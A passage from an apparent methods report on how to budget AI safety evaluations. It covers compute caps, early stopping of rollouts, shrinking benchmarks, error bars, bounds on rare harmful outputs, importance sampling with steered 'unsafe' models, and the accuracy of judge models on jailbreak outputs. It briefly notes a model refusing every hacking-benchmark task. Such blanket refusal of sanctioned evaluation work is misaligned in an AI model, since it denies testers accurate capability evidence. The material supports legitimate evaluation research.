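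Counting the best of ten attempts also assumes that somebody can tell which one succeeded. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the compute used to choose an answer as part of the same budget. On programming problems, a model that wrote three answers and picked one scored 8.6 points lower than with a single answer, largely because it sometimes failed to make a usable choice. When the first available answer was kept in those cases, the model scored 3.6 points higher than with a single answer. They also point out that an agent's actions can change its surroundings, so it can't always discard a bad attempt and start again. For example, an attacker who sets off an alarm may not be able to try again.

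### Reporting a curve and finding where it flattens

AISI and McFadyen et al. recommend reporting how the score changes with the budget. This need not cost more than producing a single score at the highest budget, because the tester can record when each task was solved and calculate the scores for all lower budgets from the same rollouts. However, in a review of ways to score agents, METR (2026) notes that someone who expects to work for a week may plan differently from someone who expects to work for a day. The early part of a long rollout could therefore differ from a rollout by an agent that knew it had a small budget.

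A curve can also show where people overtake agents. METR (2026) proposes the "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which an agent and a human expert would make equal progress. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, spending more than $10,000 on agents. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. Beyond each agent's horizon, the money would have achieved more if spent on people.

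Many published results don't include the compute limit. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including benchmark papers and system cards, and found that 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no cost cap. Readers of those sources can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a limit that was too low.

If the curve flattens, the tester can stop there. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, judged from the last doubling before the cap. This means a rise of less than 0.3 points over that doubling. The rule is hard to apply to small tests. With 12 FrontierMath problems and five attempts at each, a single late success adds 1.7 points, which can change whether the curve counts as flat.

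AISI also describes a cheaper rule based on cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high at low budgets, when almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that still fail. The budget where it is lowest suggests what an economical attacker would spend. A well-funded attacker might spend more, so a lab that stopped testing at that budget could miss what that attacker would achieve.

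Testers have to repeat this search as models improve, because a cap that was more than enough for last year's models may be too low for this year's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that scores level off past some number of tokens in every release period, but that this number grows over time.

High caps make models hard to compare if every model passes nearly every task, and METR lists this as a reason for fixing a lower budget. A lab could reasonably use a low cap to rank its models and a high one to decide whether a model is dangerous.

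### Capping dollars instead of tokens

Tokens from different models cost different amounts, so some testers set the limit in dollars. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents up to $2.10 per attempt on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% with the full amount, but would have solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80. On defensive work, where agents investigated records of past attacks, raising the same model's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. A higher cap doesn't fix every low score. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on the hacking challenges because it refused every one, so its score is weak evidence of its underlying ability.

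Dollar caps favour cheap models. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) varied the cap from $1 to $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly at the low end because its tokens were expensive, but it could do best with enough money. A dollar cap is therefore suited to estimating what an attacker with a given budget could do now. A token cap is better for comparing models over several years, because a dollar cap buys more tokens as prices fall. However, a token cap can miss most of the cost when agents run experiments. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most rollouts in METR's training contest.

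### Stopping rollouts early

Another way to save money is to stop a rollout once its result is predictable. The EarlyEval method of Shi and colleagues uses two small classifiers, one that predicts success and one that predicts failure, both trained on other agents' past rollouts on the same benchmark. After each step, they use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and passed tests and, where the benchmark has a reference solution, how closely the agent's work matches it. If either classifier is confident enough, EarlyEval stops the rollout and records the prediction as the score. In one rollout, the agent fixed a bug at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps on further checks, so an observer who knew the solution could have stopped it halfway.

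On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of rollouts early and predicted the outcome correctly for 95% of those. It saved 26% of steps, 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens. About nine of the 500 tasks would get the wrong result (5% of 35%), but some errors cancel out, and an agent's overall score changed by 1.1 points on average. The ranking of 16 agents stayed almost the same. On two other benchmarks, EarlyEval saved 13% to 25% of steps and was 89% to 97% accurate.

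Those errors are small for a developer comparing versions of a coding agent. They are more worrying in a test of dangerous abilities, because the failure classifier was trained on how earlier agents fail. It could stop a new model's run before the model recovers from a mistake that earlier agents could not recover from, and that recovery may be exactly what the lab needs to know about. It would be safer to stop only the rollouts that look like successes and let the apparent failures continue, though this would save less. EarlyEval also needs a stock of past rollouts, so it reduces the cost only of established tests.

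In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a related method for tasks with gradual scores. At each checkpoint, they forecast how much more the agent will improve and continue the run only if the gain seems worth the cost. In simulations on past rollouts, this saved about a third of the running time and lost 2.4% of the score on one benchmark and 3.3% on another. But these results are averages, and models differ in how long they keep improving. The share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% in the first part of the rollout to 48% in the last, so a lab testing a new model needs to know whether that model keeps improving late in the rollout.

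Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 rollouts capped at 1 million tokens each. The full test allowed 535 rollouts of up to 50 million tokens each, a total token limit more than 1,300 times as large. They also found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model can solve, so the smaller test can show that a model is stronger without showing what new things it can do.

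### Paying now for abilities that will soon be cheap

Cottier argues that labs should pay to test what a model can do for $1,200, even if no ordinary criminal would spend that much on one attempt, because the price of any given ability falls quickly once a model has it. By Cottier's figures, the cost of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. An expensive test therefore gives early warning of what many people will soon be able to do cheaply.

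Epoch AI's more recent *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) supports the argument but estimates a much slower fall in cost, very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. For example, a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the saving was about threefold over eight months, equivalent to about fivefold over a year. Epoch considers its earlier price data, the source of Cottier's range, weak evidence here because the data leave out reasoning models and tasks that benefit from long outputs.

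Even at the slower rate, an attempt that costs $1,200 now would cost $120 to $240 in a year and $12 to $48 in two. The cost could fall less in practice, since Epoch warns that cheap models trained to imitate stronger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. A lab could wait and run the same test for less, but by then other people could afford to use the ability too. Waiting is especially risky if the lab plans to publish the model's weights, because the lab can't take them back.

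As a rough guide, a lab worried about attackers who would spend $20 per attempt a year from now should cap its tests today at $100 to $200 per attempt.

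## Deciding how many cases to run

A few hundred cases are often enough to estimate how a model behaves on average. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 runs, which costs little for short prompts and far too much for long agent tasks.

### When a tester can try every input

Exhaustive testing means running the model on every input it could receive, which is possible only if there are few enough inputs. Suppose a company uses a model to sort incident reports, and each report is a form with six fields and five options per field. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 different forms, so at one cent each the company could test them all for about $156. It couldn't do this if the reports were free text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts that are only ten tokens long.

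Even when every form is run, the results still vary by chance, because models usually choose each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same form can get different answers. For tests where the model answers in one token without reasoning first, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that testers read the probability of each possible answer instead of sampling one. Testers can't do this for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

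Nearly all safety testing is sampling, even when a lab runs every question in a benchmark. Miller treats those questions as a random draw from a much larger set that nobody has written down.

### Shrinking a set of questions

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied how to shrink HELM, a question-and-answer test with about 65,000 questions in 16 task areas. Asking a tenth as many questions barely changed the ranking of models, but dropping whole task areas changed it a lot. A planner who is short of money should therefore keep every task area and ask fewer questions in each.

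They turned this into a procedure called Flash-HELM, which spends little on weak models and saves the full test for strong ones:

1. Run the new model on 20 questions per task area and rank it against earlier models.
2. Work out the best rank it could plausibly hold, given how far off a ranking from so few questions can be.
3. Stop if even that rank is low enough that nobody needs more precision. Otherwise repeat with 50 questions, then 200, then 1,000, then all of them.

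Suppose a model comes 30th in the first round and the ranking could be off by six places. The model is 24th at best, and Flash-HELM is designed to rank models below 20th only roughly, so testing stops there. The model has answered 20 questions in each of 16 areas, or 320 out of 65,000. That is about 200 times fewer questions, which matches the largest saving Perlitz and colleagues report. When they tried the procedure on seven models they had not used to design it, the ranks stayed within the intended precision.

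In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to choose which questions to keep. It gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as:

**p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ + β))**

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α is how strongly the answer depends on ability. If α = 2 and β = 1, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of getting the question right and a model with θ = 0 has a 27% chance. The full version uses several abilities, so θ and α become lists of numbers.

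The researchers fitted this formula to the public results of about 300 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They grouped questions with similar values of α and β and kept one from each of 100 groups. A new model answers those 100 questions, its answers give an estimate of θ, and the formula predicts how the model would do on the other 13,900. The final estimate of its MMLU score combines these predictions with its score on the 100 questions. This estimate was off by about 2 percentage points on average and by less than 4 for almost every model.

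Much of that 140-fold saving comes from plain sampling. For a model that gets 70% of MMLU right, about 330 questions chosen at random would also give an average error of 2 points. Two papers from late 2026, *HoloCosm* and *Random Is Almost Enough?*, likewise find that random subsets do well on average but vary a lot in quality. Testers usually pick one subset and reuse it for every model, so an unlucky draw affects all the results.

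Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors when a new model differs greatly from the models used to fit the formula, for example if it fails easy questions but answers hard ones. This is a serious limit for safety testing, because a lab tests a new model partly to find out whether it behaves differently from earlier ones.

### Why agent tests shrink much less

Hugging Face estimates possible savings of 100 to 200 times for static question sets and 2 to 3.5 times for agent tests. It knows of no general way to shrink tests in which the agent trains models.

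Agent tests are harder to shrink than question-and-answer tests, mainly because they are already small. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covers eight of them, each with 45 to 307 tasks. Cutting MMLU by a factor of 100 still leaves 140 questions, but a 50-task coding test would have less than one task left. An agent also has to work through each remaining task from start to finish. And the results depend on the scaffold as well as the model, so a subset that gives accurate results with one scaffold may be misleading with another.

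Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning comes from item response theory, in which the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 for a task that half of agents solve and about 0.05 for one that 5% solve. The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks, but it failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks fell in that range.

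Cutting tasks this way preserved rankings much better than scores. Across several ways of choosing tasks, the best rankings from the reduced tests had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full rankings, even for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. The share of variation in full scores that the subsets could predict fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. Accurate rankings are enough for a leaderboard, but a lab deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the score. The filter also removes tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, where a new dangerous ability would first appear.

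More tasks don't always make rankings more reliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks using a reliability scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the variation in scores reflects real differences. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored at least 0.935, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Where a benchmark had been run with only a few scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. For rankings across varied agent tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A planner comparing models would often do better to pay for a second scaffold or a second benchmark than for more tasks of the same kind.

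### Putting error bars on a score

The usual measure of uncertainty for a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions is the standard error:

**standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. A model that passes 80% of 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

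This formula makes the interval too narrow when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping, on results from Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error on DROP was about three times the one the formula gives, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. A safety test that asks for the same harmful instructions in 20 wordings has the same problem.

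When comparing two models, a tester can reduce the noise for free by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. The number of questions needed is then:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / (smallest difference worth detecting)²**

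The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a variance of 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Detecting a 1-point difference would take nine times as many, or about 8,700.

Repeating each question also reduces noise, but only the part that comes from the model's own randomness. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller shows that asking each one twice cuts the variance by a third, and that no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Running twice as many questions for the same money would cut it by half. Adding questions is therefore better when they are cheap to write, while repeats make more sense for agent tasks that took experts weeks to build.

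None of this is new to statisticians. *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates these error bars, describes all its methods as decades old and argues that testers had lacked a convenient tool. The calculations cost almost nothing to run, so a limited budget is no reason for a lab to leave them out.

### How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

The methods for shrinking tests aim to preserve averages and rankings, but safety often depends on failures too rare to affect either. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests and another does so once in 10,000. On a 14,000-question test, the first would give 14 harmful answers on average and the second 1.4. If the test were cut to 100 questions, the first would have a 90% chance of giving none and the second a 99% chance, so the two would usually look identical.

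Rare failures also matter more when more people use the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that fails on one in a million queries and receives a million queries a day will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

The standard error is no use if a test finds no failures, because the formula then gives an error of zero. A tester can instead ask how high the failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution to:

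**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

**p ≈ 3 / n**

By the rule of three, a tester who sees 300 runs without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 runs without a failure. The table shows the cost of these runs at an assumed one cent for a short prompt, at the average of $1.84 per rollout that Kapoor and colleagues paid, and at PaperBench's $400 per rollout.

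| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Short prompts ($0.01) | Agent rollouts ($1.84) | PaperBench rollouts ($400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 | $552 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $5,520 | $1.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $55,200 | $12 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $5.5 million | $1.2 billion |

The difference in cost between short and long tests is some of the best support for the idea that cost shapes what labs measure. A lab can cheaply show that a model rarely fails in short exchanges, and can afford to do the same for ordinary agent tasks. For tasks that take an agent half a day, even showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 costs more than a million dollars per behaviour.

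The cost can also grow after testing starts. A single failure in 30,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300, and getting back to 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 runs in total, with no further failures. A model is likely to pass on the first attempt only if its failure rate is well below 1 in 10,000. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure, but one that fails once in 20,000 has only a 22% chance, even though its failure rate is also below 1 in 10,000.

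The rule of three assumes that the grader catches every failure, that the test cases resemble real use and that the runs are independent. Independence is the hardest to achieve. Attempting DecepEval's 1,532 tasks 20 times each would produce 30,640 rollouts. But if deception depends mainly on the situation, those rollouts are closer to 1,532 independent cases, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 500. Spending more on rollouts of the same tasks wouldn't fix this, because the lab would need more situations.

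Repeating the same prompt tests whether a model that answers it safely once will keep doing so. Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests with no attempt to trick them. When only its most likely reply was counted, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of this could be grader error, since a judge model that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as answered harmfully even if every reply were harmless. Even so, sampling more replies changed which models looked safer, so a ranking from a small safety test may be unreliable.

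### Making rare failures easier to find

Sampling 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests would cost about $31,000 at one cent each. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 using importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Their method works as follows:

1. Build an unsafe version of the model by steering it, which means adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful replies more likely.
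2. Sample replies from the unsafe version and grade them.
3. Weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of replies.

Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful replies in 1,000 tries, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those replies. Each one therefore counts as 0.001, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about that size with 500 samples per request, which would reduce the $31,000 to about $1,600.

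The method works only if the unsafe version can produce every important kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the unsafe version rarely produces a type of failure that matters in the original, the few examples that turn up get enormous weights and make the estimate unstable. If none turn up, the estimate is too low, and nothing in the results shows this. For example, a model steered towards outright lies might never mislead by leaving something out.

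The evidence also covers only fairly common failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which can't confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a related method, which searches for inputs that trigger the failure, often finds none when the failure rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and so returns an estimate of zero. A planner could mistake that zero for evidence that the model never fails.

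Adaptive sampling doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies from the original model and pause them at intervals. They then devote more of the sampling to the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in failure, based on signals inside the model. They weight each reply so that this focus doesn't inflate the estimated failure rate. In their experiments, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. The method needs an internal signal that gives early warning of the failure, so it may help little with failures that lack one.

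Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, and importance sampling also needs the exact probabilities of its outputs. A lab has these for its own models, but an outside tester using a developer interface usually doesn't. A larger budget would only buy that tester more ordinary samples. Importance sampling would probably work less well on long agent rollouts, because each token multiplies the weights by another factor and they become unstable.

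### Forecasting from the worst cases

A lab can also test a modest number of prompts and estimate how bad the worst one would be in a much larger set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, begin by measuring each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a prompt 999 times in 1,000, that probability is 0.001, but a lab that tried the prompt only once would probably record it as safe.

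They found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts rises. If *Q(n)* is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*:

**−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)**

The constants *c* and *k* come from a line fitted to the ten worst prompts in the test. If the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, then −log Q (in base 10) falls from 4 to 3. Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies −log Q by three quarters, which gives 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 should then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the worst prompt in the test.

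Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings for this forecast. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten did so 72% of the time. The method is useful for an early warning but too imprecise to certify that a model is safe.

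The forecast assumes that the prompts people send after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers break that assumption by changing their approach when something fails. A fit to ten points also depends heavily on which prompts were in the test. The largest extrapolation in the study was about a thousandfold, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

Angell and colleagues extended this idea in 2026. They used importance sampling to estimate the risk of each request, then forecast the average and worst-case risk on requests they had not tested, and report that the forecasts were accurate. They also found that harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. Planners who use forecasting therefore need to vary the wording as well as the topic, or the worst cases in the test will be too mild.

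Forecasting requires fewer prompts but costs more per prompt. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues kept this cost down by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer instead of sampling replies. When they sampled, they took at least 100 replies per prompt. At that rate, a test with 1,000 prompts needs 100,000 replies, which would cost $1,000 at one cent each, or $184,000 for agent rollouts at $1.84 each. The researchers suggest that testers stop sampling early on prompts that clearly aren't among the worst, which could reduce the cost.

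### Requiring success every time

A single pass rate doesn't show whether a model is dependable. Hugging Face cites an agent whose success rate on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, fell from 60% on one run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If every run had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would have passed all eight on only 1.7% of tasks. It must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and much weaker on others, which running each task once can't show.

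Even on very easy tasks, models score lower when they have to be right consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Across all 18 models, requiring consistency instead of one success in four lowered scores by 8 to 80 percentage points.

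Those figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The test also measures correctness, not safety. But it shows that a model can score near 100% and still be very inconsistent, and checking for this is cheap in short tests. At one cent per answer, four answers to each of 544 questions would cost about $22 per model.

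How to interpret repeated runs depends on the property being tested. One success in eight runs may be enough to worry about for a dangerous capability, as may one failure in eight for a safeguard, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that gives in to a harmful request 1% of the time has a 63% chance of giving in at least once to someone who asks 100 times.

Repeating agent evaluations is expensive. Hugging Face estimates that running the whole $40,000 project by Kapoor and colleagues eight times would cost about $320,000, and that eight runs of PaperBench for one agent, including grading, would cost more than $75,000. These costs are a good reason for a university to run each task only once, but a weaker reason for a lab.

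A planner who can't afford eight runs of every task could run a random tenth of the tasks eight times and the rest once. For the $40,000 project, this would cost about $68,000. The planner could then roughly estimate how far the success rate falls when the agent has to succeed every time, but couldn't tell which of the other tasks the agent had passed by luck.

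## Choosing a grader and distilling a cheaper one

Every evaluation run has to be graded, and grading can cost more than the run itself. The grader can be a program, a human expert, a large judge model, or a small model trained to copy a better grader.

### What each grader costs and what it can see

PaperBench, in which agents replicate machine learning papers, allows a direct price comparison. Each paper has a rubric of narrow pass-or-fail criteria, about 416 on average. The judge model grades each criterion separately, rereading the paper and the relevant files each time, so it processes about 50 million tokens per submission.

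Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared several judges' grades with their own. They scored each judge using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge passes bad work or fails good work.

| Grader | Cost per paper | Cost for 20 papers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | $0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | $160 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | $1,320 | 0.83 |
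| o1-mini | $72 | $1,440 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | $2,400 | 0.73 |
| o1 | $830 | $16,600 | 0.84 |
| Human expert (12 hours at $100) | $1,200 | $24,000 | Treated as correct |

The rollouts for 20 papers cost about $8,000. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost twice as much as the rollouts and raise F1 by only 0.01 over o3-mini. GPT-4o cost more than o3-mini and did worse, so price is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. These are prices from March 2025, but rereading the work for every criterion makes any judge expensive. Starace and colleagues also tried grading groups of criteria together, which cut the cost tenfold on one submission with little loss of accuracy but worked badly on some others.

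A program costs almost nothing per verdict, but it can only check what somebody has managed to write as code. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, graded AI translations of mathematical theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Checking whether the Lean code compiles agreed with experts on only 17.8% of outputs, because code can compile and still state the wrong theorem. So for each problem they wrote a set of smaller theorems that together mean the same as the intended one, and used Lean to check that the translation was equivalent to the set. This agreed with experts 98.8% of the time. The checks took about ten minutes per problem to build, or 30 hours for all 178, and they work on any number of later outputs.

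Few safety properties are defined this exactly. A program can check whether an agent made a payment, but not whether the agent misled the customer about it. An expert or a judge model can assess both. *SAGE* (2026), which covers the grading of search results, reports that a verdict from a large judge model costs 92 times as much as one from a small model distilled from it, and that a person's verdict costs at least 154 times as much as the small model's.

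### Distilling a judge step by step

Judge distillation means training a small, cheap model to copy the verdicts of a costly model or of human experts. *How2Everything* (2026) describes a judge that looks for mistakes serious enough to make a set of how-to instructions fail. That isn't a safety property, but the paper gives unusually full costs. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, built a safety judge that grades how chatbots respond to people in distress. The process has six steps:

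1. Write a rubric that people can apply consistently. In How2Everything's pilot, agreement between annotators was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer examples, better training and a qualification test raised it to 0.59.
2. Collect labels from the costly grader. How2Everything's researchers had GPT-5 label 73,000 outputs from 14 models. Keeman and Keeman had a psychologist rate 201 chatbot replies and used the ratings to choose, property by property, which verdicts the small judge should copy.
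3. Train the small model on the labels. Keeman and Keeman added extra examples of failures, which are rare, and found that doing this naively scrambled how the judge ranked replies. They had to balance the extra examples more carefully.
4. Test the judge against human labels on cases it hasn't seen, including outputs from new models and from attacks. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) also submits each item three times unchanged and five times with rewording, to separate random variation from sensitivity to phrasing.
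5. Set the threshold, meaning how high the judge's score must be to count as a violation. A low threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms, which is acceptable if a person will check them.
6. Repeat the fourth step for every new model under test.

How2Everything's small judge, distilled from GPT-5, agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of 200 test examples and with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5%. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83.0%, only 2.5 percentage points more. At the paper's price of about $15 per 7,000 GPT-5 verdicts, the 73,000 training labels would have cost about $156. The human annotation used to check the judges cost $3,600, about 23 times as much.

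Keeman and Keeman's judge improved most at detecting crises that need human help, catching 92% of them. It was slightly worse than the untrained model at grading advice and personal boundaries. The evidence is preliminary because the reference verdicts depend on one psychologist, who also helped design the test. The judge is also the researchers' own product.

Distillation saves less on a safety test than the 92-fold price difference suggests. If a lab runs 56,000 agent rollouts for about $98,000, as in the earlier budget, and a large judge reads 20,000 tokens of each at $5 per million, the reading costs $5,600. Even a free judge would save only about 5% of the total. Distillation makes more sense for a judge that runs constantly, such as the one in *SAGE*, which grades tens of millions of results a day.

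A lab can also use a ready-made small judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes several, including NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, trained on a partly synthetic set of safe and unsafe exchanges, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, trained on an internal policy-labelling task. This saves the cost of training, but the lab still has to check the judge on its own model's outputs.

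### How often judges are right

A high agreement rate can be misleading when violations are rare. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared Claude and GPT-4o as judges of 250 responses, and they agreed on 95.2%. But one flagged 21 responses as unsafe and the other flagged 19. With 12 disagreements in total, they must have agreed on only 14 of the 26 responses that at least one of them flagged. Cohen's kappa allows for this by removing the agreement that chance would produce:

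**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Two judges who flagged 21 and 19 responses at random would agree 85.3% of the time. The observed agreement was 95.2%, so kappa is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.67. The Claude judge agreed more closely with a human annotator. Their kappa was 0.86 for unsafe answers on a set of 185 responses.

People also disagree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges and people rated the severity of unsafe output on a five-point scale. The judges gave the same rating as a human annotator for 86.7% of final answers, and pairs of annotators agreed on 84.3%. The comparison used only 80 samples, so it doesn't show that judges are better than people. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that several models with 32 billion or more parameters agreed closely with people on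 basic quality and security tasks, with a top F1 of about 0.96. Specialised judges were reliable only within their speciality.

Judges do much worse on outputs produced under attack. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both from 2024, each supplied a fine-tuned judge that researchers use to measure whether an attack made a model comply with a harmful request. Such judges had agreed closely with people on their developers' test sets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared HarmBench's judge and three others with 6,642 human labels of attack outputs, and found the judges only slightly more accurate than chance. Changing the threshold didn't help. Across attacks on one model, one judge, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on a measure that covers all thresholds and gives 0.5 for guessing.

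This result exaggerates how bad judges are overall. The researchers labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But the flagged outputs are the ones that count as successful attacks. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 (22%) as harmful, so nearly four in five of the apparent successes were false alarms. That assumes the counts are right, because the paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round.

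### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly overstate how common a rare behaviour is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 rollouts contain a violation, and the judge catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of harmless rollouts (its specificity).

| | Violations | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
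| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge reports a rate of 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. It would report 2% for a model that never misbehaved, so the two models would look more alike than they are.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it, the observed rate is the sum of the violations caught and the false alarms:

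**observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Solving for the true rate gives:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 1%.

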